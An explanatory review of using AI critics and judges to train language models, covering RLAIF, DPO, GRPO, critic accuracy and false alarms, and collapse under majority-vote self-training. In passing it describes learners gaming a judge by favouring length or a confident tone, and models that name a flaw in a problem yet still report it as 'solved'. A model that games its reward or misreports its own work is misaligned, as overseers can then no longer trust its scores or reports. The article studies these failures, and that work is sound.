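# Stronger AI models as critics of weaker ones: compounding error, false agreement and hidden failure in feedback loops

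## How one model's criticism is used to train another

After its first training on raw text, a language model learns from ratings or corrections of what it writes. A training procedure uses this feedback to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that better-rated text becomes more likely. People used to supply most of this feedback, but other language models now supply much of it by writing criticisms, picking the better of two answers, or giving scores. This practice is commonly called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), although some versions involve no reinforcement learning. It costs far less than paying people to read, and it may offer a way to supervise work that people can no longer check well. However, the models that give the feedback make errors of their own.

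Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with written criticism from the much larger Qwen3-235B. One problem was to find the largest possible sum of the cubes of 1,970 positive integers that add up to 2,007. The small model correctly chose to make one integer 38 and all the others 1, and correctly cubed 38 to get 54,872. But when it added 1,969 for the 1s, it wrote 57,841, then added 1,969 again and gave 59,110 as its answer. The large model approved the plan, pointed to the addition and supplied the correct sum, 56,841. The small model gave that answer on its second try.

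The criticism was incomplete because it attributed the whole error to one slip and did not mention the double addition. It also revealed the answer. It still led to a correct second attempt.

So far the small model itself has not changed, so it could make the same mistake in a new conversation. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feedback that improves a single episode from feedback that alters the weights. Song and colleagues alter the weights by training the model to make the revised answer more likely when it sees only the original question, without the first attempt or the criticism. Leaving these out matters a good deal. On a logic puzzle about who is lying, this method raised first-try accuracy from 6% to 80%. Ordinary reinforcement learning that left the criticism in view mostly taught the model to use a critic, which it did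 not have at test time. That model reached 64% after hearing criticism but only 35% on its first try.

The parts of this loop are the same in nearly every method, but their names vary. The *learner*, which papers usually call the policy, is the model being trained. It receives a *prompt* and writes an answer. The answer goes to a *critic*, which writes an assessment of its faults, or to a *judge*, which many papers call a verifier and which turns the answer into a score, a verdict or a preference. The output of the critic or judge is the *signal*. The *update* changes the learner's weights, and the changed model writes the next answers. *Evaluation* then measures the result on questions outside the training set.

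In the cubes example, the critic saw the question and the attempt but no correct solution. A judge in that position is *reference-free* and has to rely on its own knowledge. Evaluation may also depend on a model's scores. Song and colleagues could mark the puzzles right or wrong, but for general writing tasks they used scores from GPT-4.1-mini.

### From criticism to weights

The simplest method is to fine-tune the learner to imitate revised answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, did this at Anthropic with a list of roughly ten written principles. In one example, they asked a model for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and it recommended an invented app. They then asked the same model to say what was harmful in its reply and to rewrite it. The rewrite called the break-in an invasion of privacy and advised against it. After several such passes, each with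 a randomly drawn principle, they fine-tuned a model on the final versions. The training data doesn't include the criticism, and the learner also imitates any bad revisions that aren't filtered out.

A second route uses preference pairs. The judge sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. Bai and colleagues used such comparisons in the second stage of their method: they trained a separate preference model to predict the choices, and then trained the learner to score well with it. (The comparisons for harmlessness came from a model, those for helpfulness from people.) *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, removed the separate model. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, training minimises

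$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the learner's probability for an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, usually the learner as it was before this training, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training pushes the learner to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one by more than the frozen copy does. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the learner close to the frozen copy. The formula only compares the two answers with each other, so if both are wrong, the pair still pushes the learner toward one of them.

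In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used DPO in a loop where the same model writes and scores the answers. The model writes four answers to a prompt and scores each out of five against a short list of criteria. Each answer is scored three times, and the scores are averaged to reduce noise. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, unless their scores are tied. DPO on these pairs produces the next model, which writes and scores the answers for the following round.

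The third route is reinforcement learning on a score. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) asked a model which of two summaries was better and recorded the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2". They asked twice, swapping the order of the summaries, because the order biased the choice. A reward model learned to predict these preferences, and the learner then trained against the reward model. In a more direct variant, the judging model rates each answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the rating serves as the reward.

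A single rating hides its reasons, so many recent methods use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that the judge checks one by one. In the notation of Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $s$ is the judge's score on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is its weight.

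Whatever produces the score, the training procedure has to decide whether it is a good one, and a score of 6 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a simple answer to this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The learner writes several answers to the same question, and each reward counts only relative to the average of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

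Suppose the learner writes eight answers, of which two earn a reward of 1 and six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the two rewarded answers a value of about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58. The update then makes the two rewarded answers more likely and the other six less likely.

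A judge that overrates every answer by the same amount therefore does no harm, because the surplus cancels. Harm comes from score differences between answers to the same question that do not reflect quality. A group of answers with identical rewards gives no training signal, so *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) trains only on groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. Song and colleagues faced the same problem because good criticism makes nearly all second attempts correct. If 95% are correct, about two thirds of all groups of eight contain no failure and so give no signal. Song and colleagues therefore measured each second attempt against the average of the *first* attempts.

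Tayal and colleagues arrange methods like these by how much of the critic's judgment is used in training, from the full text of a criticism down to a single number. When Song and colleagues replaced the criticism with one sentence on whether the previous answer was correct, their method did worse. But numbers and preferences have probably spread because they are easy to collect in bulk and fit standard training software. Researchers first used AI feedback for summaries and harmless dialogue. Shan and Shao now list rubric methods for reasoning, for agents that carry out research and other long tasks, and for models that handle images and sound. Nine of the nineteen methods they tabulate train with GRPO or an extension of it.

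### Stronger, equal and weaker critics

In the cubes example, the critic is stronger than the learner, which is the most intuitive arrangement. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the same arrangement. A 4-billion-parameter model lists the errors in a smaller model's wrong solutions, and the smaller model rewrites each solution from the last error onward. The critic is also given the correct answer, so it can criticise work on problems it could not solve.

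It is unclear how much a critic's extra strength helps the learner. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, human evaluators preferred the AI-trained learner's summaries to those of a fine-tuned baseline 71% of the time when the judge was much larger than the learner, and 68% of the time when the two were the same size. For helpful dialogue, the judge was the learner's own starting version, and evaluators preferred the trained learner to the baseline 66% of the time. These were 2023 models on fairly easy tasks, where the judge perhaps had little to get wrong. Still, the results show that a feedback loop can improve a learner even when the critic has no information that the learner lacks.

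Training is called *self-rewarding* when the signal comes from the learner or its own sampled answers. "Self-improvement" is a broader term and less specific about which model criticises which. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any automated loop that runs without continuing human supervision, including loops with outside teachers, critics and verifiers.

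A critic can also be weaker than the learner, though reports conflict on how well this works. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) trains a strong model on a weak model's criticisms after filtering them. The strong model revises its answer in response to each criticism, and the criticism is kept only if the revised answer is correct and the criticism was relevant and useful as guidance. In *TraceForge* (2026), the critic had to tell genuine reasoning traces from generated ones. A critic smaller than the generator learned superficial shortcuts within a few hundred steps and gave the generator nothing to learn from. Using a critic at least as large as the generator fixed this.

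The two results are compatible if the difference lies in whether anything checks the critic. In the first system, a correctness check filters out the weak critic's bad advice. The second system used the critic's verdict as the training signal without checking it. This explanation is a natural conjecture, but it rests on two systems with quite different tasks.

A strong critic can also end up doing a good part of the task itself, as Qwen3-235B did when it supplied the sum. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) looks at critics that guide coding agents while they work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote detailed criticisms, and in 23 of 50 tasks, more than 30% of the lines in the final code came straight from the critic. For a critic with 8 billion parameters, smaller than the agents it guided, training on high-level advice alone worked better.

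The critic can stay fixed or be updated during training. A fixed reward model learns from the answers that the learner gave at the start. As training changes the learner, its answers look less like those examples, and the reward model becomes out of date. Lee and colleagues mention periodic retraining as a remedy, which takes time, and their direct variant avoids the problem by having a general-purpose model score the answers. Yuan and colleagues use one model as both learner and judge, so the judge changes with the learner, and they saw gains over three rounds. *TraceForge* trains two separate models against each other for five rounds, and every generated trace that fools the critic is added to the critic's training data. An updated judge can keep pace with the learner, but it can also drift along with it, and Shan and Shao list feedback loops and drifting criteria among the risks of updating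 both together.

### Why checking might be easier, and what it means to check badly

The case for using one model's criticism to train another rests on the idea that checking an answer takes less skill than producing one. In the cubes problem, producing the answer requires the insight that one large number beats many middling ones, while catching the final error requires only one addition. If this holds widely, even a critic no better than the learner can give useful feedback.

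*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* reports tests of a larger model on 85 wrong solutions by a small model, all to problems that the larger model usually solves. The larger model got 82% right when it started from scratch, but 29% when it had to continue from a late point in the small model's wrong solution, and half of its failures then ended in the small model's own wrong answer. When it had to list the errors without seeing the correct answer, 73% to 81% of the errors it listed were real, and that share hardly depended on whether it could have continued correctly. Another model verified the listed errors, and the figure leaves out errors that the critic missed. The results show that finding errors in a solution and continuing it correctly are separate abilities, and that a model can follow an error that it is able to point out. They don't show that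 checking is easier than solving, because the larger model could solve most of these problems from scratch.

Tayal and colleagues note that self-correction gets worse when critic and author share blind spots, and that rereading its answer does not fill a gap in a model's knowledge. Some judgments will therefore be wrong, and it helps to separate the two ways a judge can err.

Suppose the judge grades ten answers, four right and six wrong, and accepts three of the right ones and two of the wrong ones. Its *true-positive rate*, the share of right answers that it accepts, is 75%. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that it accepts, is about 33%. Five answers earn a reward, and two of those are wrong. If the learner then gets harder questions, so that only one answer in ten is right, and both rates stay the same, the judge will accept on average 0.75 right answers and three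 wrong ones. Four out of five rewarded answers are then wrong. Within a group, GRPO reinforces a wrong answer that the judge accepts as strongly as a right one.

Loops of this kind can fail in three ways. They can reinforce the learner's mistakes, either because the judge accepts them or because the learner's own answers supply the training signal. They can teach the learner to produce whatever the judge tends to score highly, such as long answers or a confident tone, at the expense of the task. They can also make the remaining failures harder for evaluators to see, if training removes the errors that the judge notices and leaves the others. Using a stronger model as the judge should at least let fewer wrong answers through, but the learner is still rewarded according to the judge's verdict, even when that verdict is wrong.

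## How accurate AI criticism is and when it helps

A critic's errors carry over into the feedback loop, so it makes sense to test critics before training models on their feedback. A useful critic has to notice that an answer is faulty, identify the fault, and describe it well enough for the learner to fix it. Models can often do one of these things but not the next.

### Recognising a fault and stating it

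Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, fine-tuned models at OpenAI to summarise some aspect of a text, judge whether a summary has flaws, point out a flaw, and write a better version. The same model learned all of these tasks, so any information it used to judge a summary should also have been available when it criticised that summary.

The researchers compared a model's ability to judge answers with its ability to criticise them by using each to choose between two answers to the same question. G is the average quality of a single answer. D is the average quality of the answers chosen when the model's own yes-or-no judgment decides which of the two is less likely to be flawed. C is the average quality of the answers chosen when the model writes a criticism of each, a person or a program checks whether the criticism is valid and how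 serious the fault is, and the answer with the lesser fault wins. D and C nearly always exceeded G, so both kinds of judgment carried real information. The difference D − C measures how much a model can recognise but does not put into words.

For summaries, D (how well a model recognizes flawed answers) was higher than C (how well it points out the flaws), and the gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. D was also higher for a logic task, but lower for addition and a reading-comprehension test. These differences are hard to interpret because each measure has its own advantage. C benefits because someone checks the criticism, so a model can guess at a flaw with little penalty for being wrong. D benefits because a model may pick up cues that are not flaws, such as the style of a person who tends to write poor summaries. Still, Saunders and colleagues found no clear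 sign that larger models were closing the gap.

A model's criticisms helped reviewers find flaws in summaries that people had written to mislead. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the criticisms. About the same share of the points they raised were valid (73% without the criticisms and 71% with them).

The evidence that criticism helps a model improve its own summaries was weaker. Small models did not write better summaries after a criticism. Large models did, but they also improved when they rewrote their summaries without one. Criticism beat plain rewriting only when the model wrote several criticisms and kept the one it rated most helpful, and choosing the best of several plain rewrites may have worked even better. Any experiment testing whether a critic improves a model's work therefore needs to include a comparison with second attempts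 made without the critic.

### Thoroughness and false alarms

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic for computer code called CriticGPT. Their main difficulty was that people often missed bugs themselves, so they could not easily tell good criticism from bad. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and to describe each one as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries. Because they knew what the bugs were, they could then rank several criticisms of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train a model of the GPT-4 family to score well on it. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse.

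Contractors preferred the model's criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors, and in more than 80% on code with inserted bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about fifty minutes on a review. However, the models reported far more invented bugs and trivial complaints than the people did. CriticGPT's rate was lower than ordinary ChatGPT's but still high, and the rate for a person working with CriticGPT was between those of people alone and CriticGPT alone.

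Catching more bugs and inventing more bugs went together, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include any given real problem and also more likely to include a spurious one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance. Their system wrote 28 candidate criticisms for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward} + b \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

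A larger $b$ gave more thorough criticism but more false alarms. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training a learner, because finding out would have required a separate training run at each setting, and they trained no learner on the criticisms. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but noted that this could fail if critics introduced consistent biases of their own.

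CriticGPT also checked ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Among the answers it flagged, a second reviewer who saw the criticism confirmed a substantial problem in 24% of cases. Second reviewers who saw no criticism marked down only 6% of answers rated "flawless" to a similar degree. The critic evidently pointed people to real faults, but reviewers did not confirm a substantial problem in about three in four of the answers it flagged.

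### What current models get wrong

Models now find planted bugs in short programs almost every time. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, review Python and Java programs. These are mostly small, fast models, not the strongest available. When they gave only a verdict, they accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. When they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix, those rates were 0.8% and 5.9%. Other models judged that 99.5% of the explanations for correct rejections named the planted bug, and 93.1% of the proposed fixes passed the task's tests.

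Asking for full criticism thus produced a few more false alarms, but it also produced a usable repair nearly every time. Even a low rate of false alarms can make many rejections wrong when most of the work is sound. If 10 of 100 programs are buggy, the second set of rates gives about 10 correct rejections and 5 wrong ones. If only one of the 100 is buggy, about six of every seven rejections are wrong.

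Farrag repeated an earlier study in which models rejected, on average, 60.7% of programs labelled correct when asked to explain and fix. With the same scoring, the newer models rejected 20.3%. Much of the gap between 20.3% and 5.9% came from faulty labels. The earlier study's verification code never ran the tests for one of its benchmarks, and 79 programs that had passed a first audit of the labels turned out to have defects, so many of the critics' apparent mistakes were correct rejections.

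Performance on short programs does not carry over to every task. Farrag cites a hardware design benchmark on which twelve current models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct designs, though all but one missed at most 3.5% of faulty ones. In *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models object to flawed questions that combine text and images, models that caught more errors could also raise more false alarms. Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 erred the other way in the multi-round code reviews of *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), reporting few defects and missing many.

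A more capable model is not always a better critic. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared five models on 150 code reviews. Claude Haiku 4.5 found more of the defects than the larger Sonnet 4.6, with a better overall balance of hits and false alarms. Almost none of the models noticed certain performance problems, such as code that queries a database far more often than it needs to. A stronger critic that misses the same problems could leave a weaker model's habit of writing such code uncorrected.

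Models can also describe a fault in their reply but leave it out of their final verdict. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models mechanics problems, some of them made physically impossible by changing one number or assumption. Each reply had to end with a status, "solved" or "cannot solve". Three models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, rejected all 30 impossible problems. Three others, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject the impossible problem in 12 of their 90 combined replies. In 11 of those 12, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected version of the problem, and reported the original as "solved".

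A program that reads only the status of such a reply misses the flaw, which a person reading the whole reply would see. The test used flawed questions, not another model's answers, so it applies to critics only by analogy. But training loops often keep only the verdict. When the status field included a "flawed" option and a prompt for a reason, Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 9, but solved only 19 of the 30 valid ones, down from 24.

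### Correct verdicts that do not help the learner

A learner may gain nothing from a critic even when the critic's verdicts are mostly right. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found this in *RefCritic*, on the 2025 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. They first had two 14-billion-parameter models each criticise and then revise their own solutions. They then fine-tuned a copy of each model on about 10,000 criticisms by a larger model, keeping only those with correct verdicts, and used the copy as the critic.

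| Learner | Accuracy without criticism | Critic | Critic's verdicts correct | Learner's accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.4% | Itself | 51.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.4% | Fine-tuned copy | 80.6% | 15.0% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 49.2% | Itself | 71.5% | 52.1% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 49.2% | Fine-tuned copy | 78.9% | 51.4% |

For Qwen2.5-14B, the critic's accuracy rose by almost 29 points and the learner's by half a point. For R1-Qwen-14B, the better critic probably made little difference. One result suggests that it slightly lowered the learner's accuracy, but Tang and colleagues elsewhere report 50.0% and 51.3% for the same two settings.

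Part of the explanation may be that Qwen2.5-14B gets about 86% of these problems wrong. If the test used its answers unfiltered, a critic that rejected every one would be right 86% of the time but give the learner no information. Tang and colleagues themselves point to the text of the criticisms, in which the fine-tuned critics often reached the right verdict through poor reasoning and made suggestions that were vague or merely restated the problem.

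Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, noticed a similar tendency in critics to follow a solution's reasoning line by line and then approve it. They had a model examine each step a second time, by a different method or by attacking the first criticism, and trained a 7-billion-parameter critic on the combined text. This critic detected errors better than much larger models did, but the paper's own showcase example suggests some caution. The problem asks for four consecutive positive even integers whose sum is a perfect square, $y^2$. The solution asserts that $y-2$ and $y+2$ must both be divisible by 4. An ordinary critic repeats this and approves. The trained critic argues at length that $y$ need only be even, and rejects the step. But the assertion is true. If $y$ were 8, for example, the first integer would be 13, which isn't even. The solution can be faulted for not proving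 its claim, but the long, careful-looking criticism gives the wrong reason.

Tang and colleagues tried to make criticism useful by rewarding usefulness directly. Their critic's reward was

$$R = R_j + \lambda R_r$$

where $R_j$ is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. When the critic correctly rejects a wrong solution, the learner writes eight revisions, and $R_r$ is the share of them that are correct. In all other cases $R_r$ is zero. Training first with $\lambda = 0$, so that only verdicts counted, raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy after revision from 15.0% to 18.5%. A further stage with $\lambda = 1$ brought it to 21.2%, whereas the same further stage with $\lambda = 0$ reached 19.6%.

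The reward for useful criticism therefore added 1.6 points, but reinforcement learning on verdicts alone added more. This complicates the conclusion from the table. Accurate verdicts and useful criticism can improve together if the critic has to reason its way to a verdict. That may have happened here, since the average criticism grew from about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) to 3,500. Imitating another model's criticisms apparently taught the critic their form but little of the reasoning behind them. Both rewards also require known correct answers to the training problems. The benefit was smaller outside mathematics, and on hard science questions the critic raised R1-Qwen-14B's score only from 58.7% to 59.3%.

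### Copying the stronger model instead

When the critic is stronger than the learner, it can instead write the answers itself, and the learner can be trained to imitate them. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. The usual procedure at the time was to fine-tune a model on answers by GPT-3.5 and then train it further on GPT-4's preferences between pairs of answers. The second stage looked very effective, raising most models' win rate against a reference model by more than 10 percentage points.

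But GPT-4 was also a better writer than GPT-3.5. Sharma and colleagues found that fine-tuning on GPT-4's own answers matched or beat fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers and then training on GPT-4's preferences, for every model they tried. When GPT-4 supplied both the example answers and the preferences, the preference stage added little or nothing. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4. Feedback did no better even though the test favoured it, since the model that supplied the preferences also judged the final answers.

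They use a toy problem to suggest why imitating a stronger model can work better than learning from feedback. A learner chooses among 100 possible actions and mostly picks ones around the 40th percentile of quality, while the stronger model's choices centre on the 80th. Preferences between the learner's own choices move it upward, but they can't reinforce excellent actions that it never tries. Imitation takes it directly to around the 80th percentile. The toy problem also suggests that feedback could take the learner further than imitation if the learner sometimes produces answers better than the stronger model's typical ones and the judge can identify them.

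So a gain after training with a stronger critic does not by itself show that the criticism caused it. The learner may have received some of the stronger model's knowledge indirectly, as the small model did when Qwen3-235B gave it the correct sum. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) found that training on criticisms by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 worked better than training on a model's own criticisms, which fits that reading but does not prove it. Sharma and colleagues studied 2024 models on everyday chat requests, and they expressly limit their claim to AI feedback as people practised it then. Their comparison of feedback with imitation still seems the right one to ask for. The case for feedback is stronger when no available model writes better answers than the learner, since the learner then has nothing to gain from imitation.

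### What a weak critic can add

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* describes a case in which a weaker model criticized a stronger one. On its own, the critic, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 40.00% of 60 AIME problems, and the learner, Qwen3-8B, solved 71.67%. The learner reached 75.00% after reading the critic's feedback and revising its answers.

This is a smaller result than the title suggests. The stronger model's weights did not change, so it learned nothing, and the improvement was only two problems, from 43 to 45. The comparison also lacks a baseline in which the model revises without any criticism, an approach that did well in the work by Saunders and colleagues. With another pair of models, the gain on a test of following precise instructions was much larger, from 61.61% to 72.11%, though it is also unclear how much of that gain came from the criticism. On graduate-level science questions, the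 gain was 1.5 points.

The quality of the criticism mattered there. The experimenters took a criticism that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and applied it to other attempts at the same question. With four attempts per science question, the model then got at least one attempt right on 68.18% of the questions, compared with 74.75% with no criticism and 77.27% with the ordinary criticisms.

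The training experiments change the model's weights. On science questions, a 4-billion-parameter learner with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic rose from 38.22% to a peak of 42.67%, then fell to 39.26% four rounds later. The gain in following instructions lasted better, with the score rising from 61.60% to 68.69% by the end of training. Both runs kept only criticisms that led to correct revisions, so the right answers had to be known. The method can help a model learn more from such problems, but the experiments do not yet show how a weak model could supervise a stronger one on problems that nobody can check, which is the situation that motivates the work.

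### When revision is a net gain

These results are easier to compare with a little bookkeeping. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are right before criticism, $f$ the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and $d$ the share of right answers that it damages. Accuracy after revision is

$$p' = p + (1-p)f - pd$$

so criticism helps only if $(1-p)f > pd$. The critic influences both rates. To fix an answer, it has to notice the fault and the learner has to be able to repair it, and the critics that Tang and colleagues trained by imitation seem to have failed at the second step. Damage starts with a false alarm, and it depends on how readily the learner gives up a correct answer when criticised.

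In one test in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 30 competition problems and got 7 right. A second model, trained on its own criticisms, then criticised and corrected those answers, which brought the total to 10. It fixed four of the 23 wrong answers and spoiled one of the seven right ones. At the same rates, if a learner began with 20 right answers, the critic would fix about 1.7 wrong answers and spoil about 2.9 right ones, leaving the learner worse off. The counts are far too small to predict anything, but they illustrate how the same critic can help a weak learner and harm a strong one. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), an explicit self-criticism step also helped the weaker model more, raising a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 27.5% to 32.5% on one set of competition problems and a 7-billion-parameter model from 65.0% to 67.5%.

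How often revision makes answers worse varies widely between models. In *CriticGen* (2026), it did so for 27.42% of answers with Mistral-7B and 6.72% with a model of similar size trained specifically to turn its assessments into revisions. Running tests on revised code, or checking a revised answer against a known solution, can prevent much of this damage because spoiled answers can be discarded. With such a check, even a mediocre critic is useful if it sometimes leads to a repair that the learner would not have found by trying again. Without one, as the learner improves, the critic must raise fewer and fewer false alarms or repair a larger share of the remaining errors for revision to fix as many answers as it spoils.

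## How a model's wrong answers become its own training targets

In a training loop, a wrong verdict also affects the learner's later answers. The simplest such loop has no separate judge. The learner answers each question several times, and each sample earns a reward of 1 if it gives the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Zuo and colleagues introduced this majority-vote reward in 2025 as test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), so named because a model can train this way on the test questions themselves, without their solutions.

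Majority-vote reward relies on right answers agreeing with one another more than wrong ones do, which is often the case. In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on the harder problems in MATH, a competition mathematics dataset. Majority-vote reward raised its average score on seven tests of mathematics, code and science from 50.4% to 54.9%. Rewards based on the correct answers raised it to 57.9%, so majority voting achieved more than half of that gain without anyone supplying a solution.

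When the most common answer is wrong, the vote rewards it. Suppose the correct answer is 15, and out of eight samples, five give 12, two give 15 and one gives 20. The five samples that give 12 earn the reward, and the two correct ones earn nothing. On this question, the vote is equivalent to a judge with a true-positive rate of zero and a false-positive rate of five in six.

### Three samples on one question

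Yang and colleagues analyse this by following one prompt through training. They treat all wrong answers as the same answer, so the learner is right with probability $p$ and wrong with probability $1-p$. With three samples per step, GRPO changes nothing when all three agree, because they earn the same reward. The learner changes only when the samples split two to one. Two right answers and one wrong occur with probability $3p^2(1-p)$, and the update favours the right answer. One right and two wrong occur with probability $3p(1-p)^2$, and the update favours the wrong answer by the same amount.

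On the scale of log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, that amount is $\sqrt{2}/3$ times the learning rate. Leaving out the learning rate, the average push per step is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{3}\left[3p^2(1-p) - 3p(1-p)^2\right] = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{3}\cdot 3p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

At $p = 0.4$, the helpful split has a probability of 0.288 and the harmful one 0.432, so the part after the constant is −0.144. At $p = 0.6$, the two probabilities are swapped and it is +0.144. A learner that starts at 0.4 therefore drifts down, and the further it falls, the more often the wrong answer wins the vote. Near zero, almost every group is unanimous, so the downward push fades, along with any signal that could bring the right answer back. Yang and colleagues prove that, for any odd number of samples from three up, the probability of a right answer goes to zero if it starts below one half and to one if it starts above.

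Drawing more samples does not help a learner that favors the wrong answer. If each sample is correct with probability $p = 0.4$, the majority is wrong 65% of the time with three samples and 79% of the time with fifteen. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in the vote. Error from unlucky sampling shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows, but when the learner's most likely answer is wrong, more samples only make the wrong label more certain. The paper's method, which makes smaller changes to the learner when the vote is close, matched or beat the best earlier variant in 24 of 30 settings. It addresses only sampling error, because a large majority for a wrong answer can't be distinguished from one for a right answer without outside information.

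The threshold of one half comes from treating all wrong answers as a single answer. In practice the right answer only has to be the most common one, so a learner that is right 30% of the time can still win the vote if its errors are scattered over many different answers. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, try to recover right answers that lose the vote. They also compare how similar the samples' reasoning is and how confident the model was in each, so that a small group of samples with similar reasoning can beat a larger group whose reasoning varies more. This method still uses only the learner's own samples, and it can help only where right answers come from more consistent or more confident reasoning than wrong ones.

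### What happens in long training runs

If the one-prompt analysis holds in practice, majority-vote training should sort problems into those the learner always solves and those it never solves. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports a very similar result from training Qwen2.5-1.5B on 375,000 generated arithmetic problems. Before training, 41.5% of the model's answers on a separate test were right, and it solved 89.2% of the problems at least once in sixteen tries. After majority-vote training, 57.4% of its answers were right, but it solved only 60.2% of the problems at least once. These two figures are close, which means the model almost always solved the problems it could still solve, but it had lost nearly a third of the problems it could sometimes solve before. Training on the correct answers instead also made the model consistent, but with 93.2%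 of its answers right and 95.5% of the problems solved at least once.

Tan and colleagues describe the loop with three measures. *Reward noise* is the average distance between the reward $r_i$ that a sample earned and the reward $r_i^*$ that it deserved:

$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - r_i^*|$$

where $G$ is the number of samples. In the example with eight samples, seven earned the wrong reward, and the noise is 7/8. *Coupling* measures how closely the reward follows the learner's own opinion. It is

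$$\rho_{\text{selfbias}} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - \tilde{r}_i|$$

where $\tilde{r}_i$ is the reward that the sample would have earned from the learner's own votes alone. For plain majority vote the coupling is always 1. The third measure is the balance between rewarding wrong answers and failing to reward right ones.

To study these separately, the experiments started from correct rewards and added errors of a chosen kind. More noise slowed training and lowered the final accuracy, and enough noise made training collapse. With the total noise held constant, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than withholding reward from right ones. Strong coupling improved the result when it occurred on questions where the majority was right, but worsened it when it occurred on questions where the majority was wrong.

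They then used the true answers to correct some of the rewards in ordinary majority-vote training. Without corrections, it reached 57.6%. Removing 10% of the rewards for wrong answers raised this to 66.6%, removing 30% to 75.4%, and removing all of them to 96.0%. Adding every missing reward for right answers raised it only to 74.8%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a wrong majority always has at least as many samples as the right answer it outvotes, so there are more false rewards to correct than missing ones. Even so, the learner reached 96.0% without training on the right answers to questions where the majority was wrong. With every false reward removed, those questions earned no reward and dropped out of training. A learner without the true answers could not do this, because it could not tell which rewards were false.

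Longer runs on more varied problems can end in collapse. Yang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B improved under TTRL and then lost accuracy sharply late in training, while Llama-3.1-8B declined steadily. The share of majority labels that were correct also fell. By the end, both models scored about 22 percentage points lower on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 problems, than the same models trained with a partner. (The 54.9% average given earlier presumably comes from before the collapse, since the gap on MATH-500 in that comparison is only two points.) A version of Qwen2.5 that also takes images as input fell from an average of 51.9% to 48.0% after TTRL on one set of training problems but held steady at 52.0% on another.

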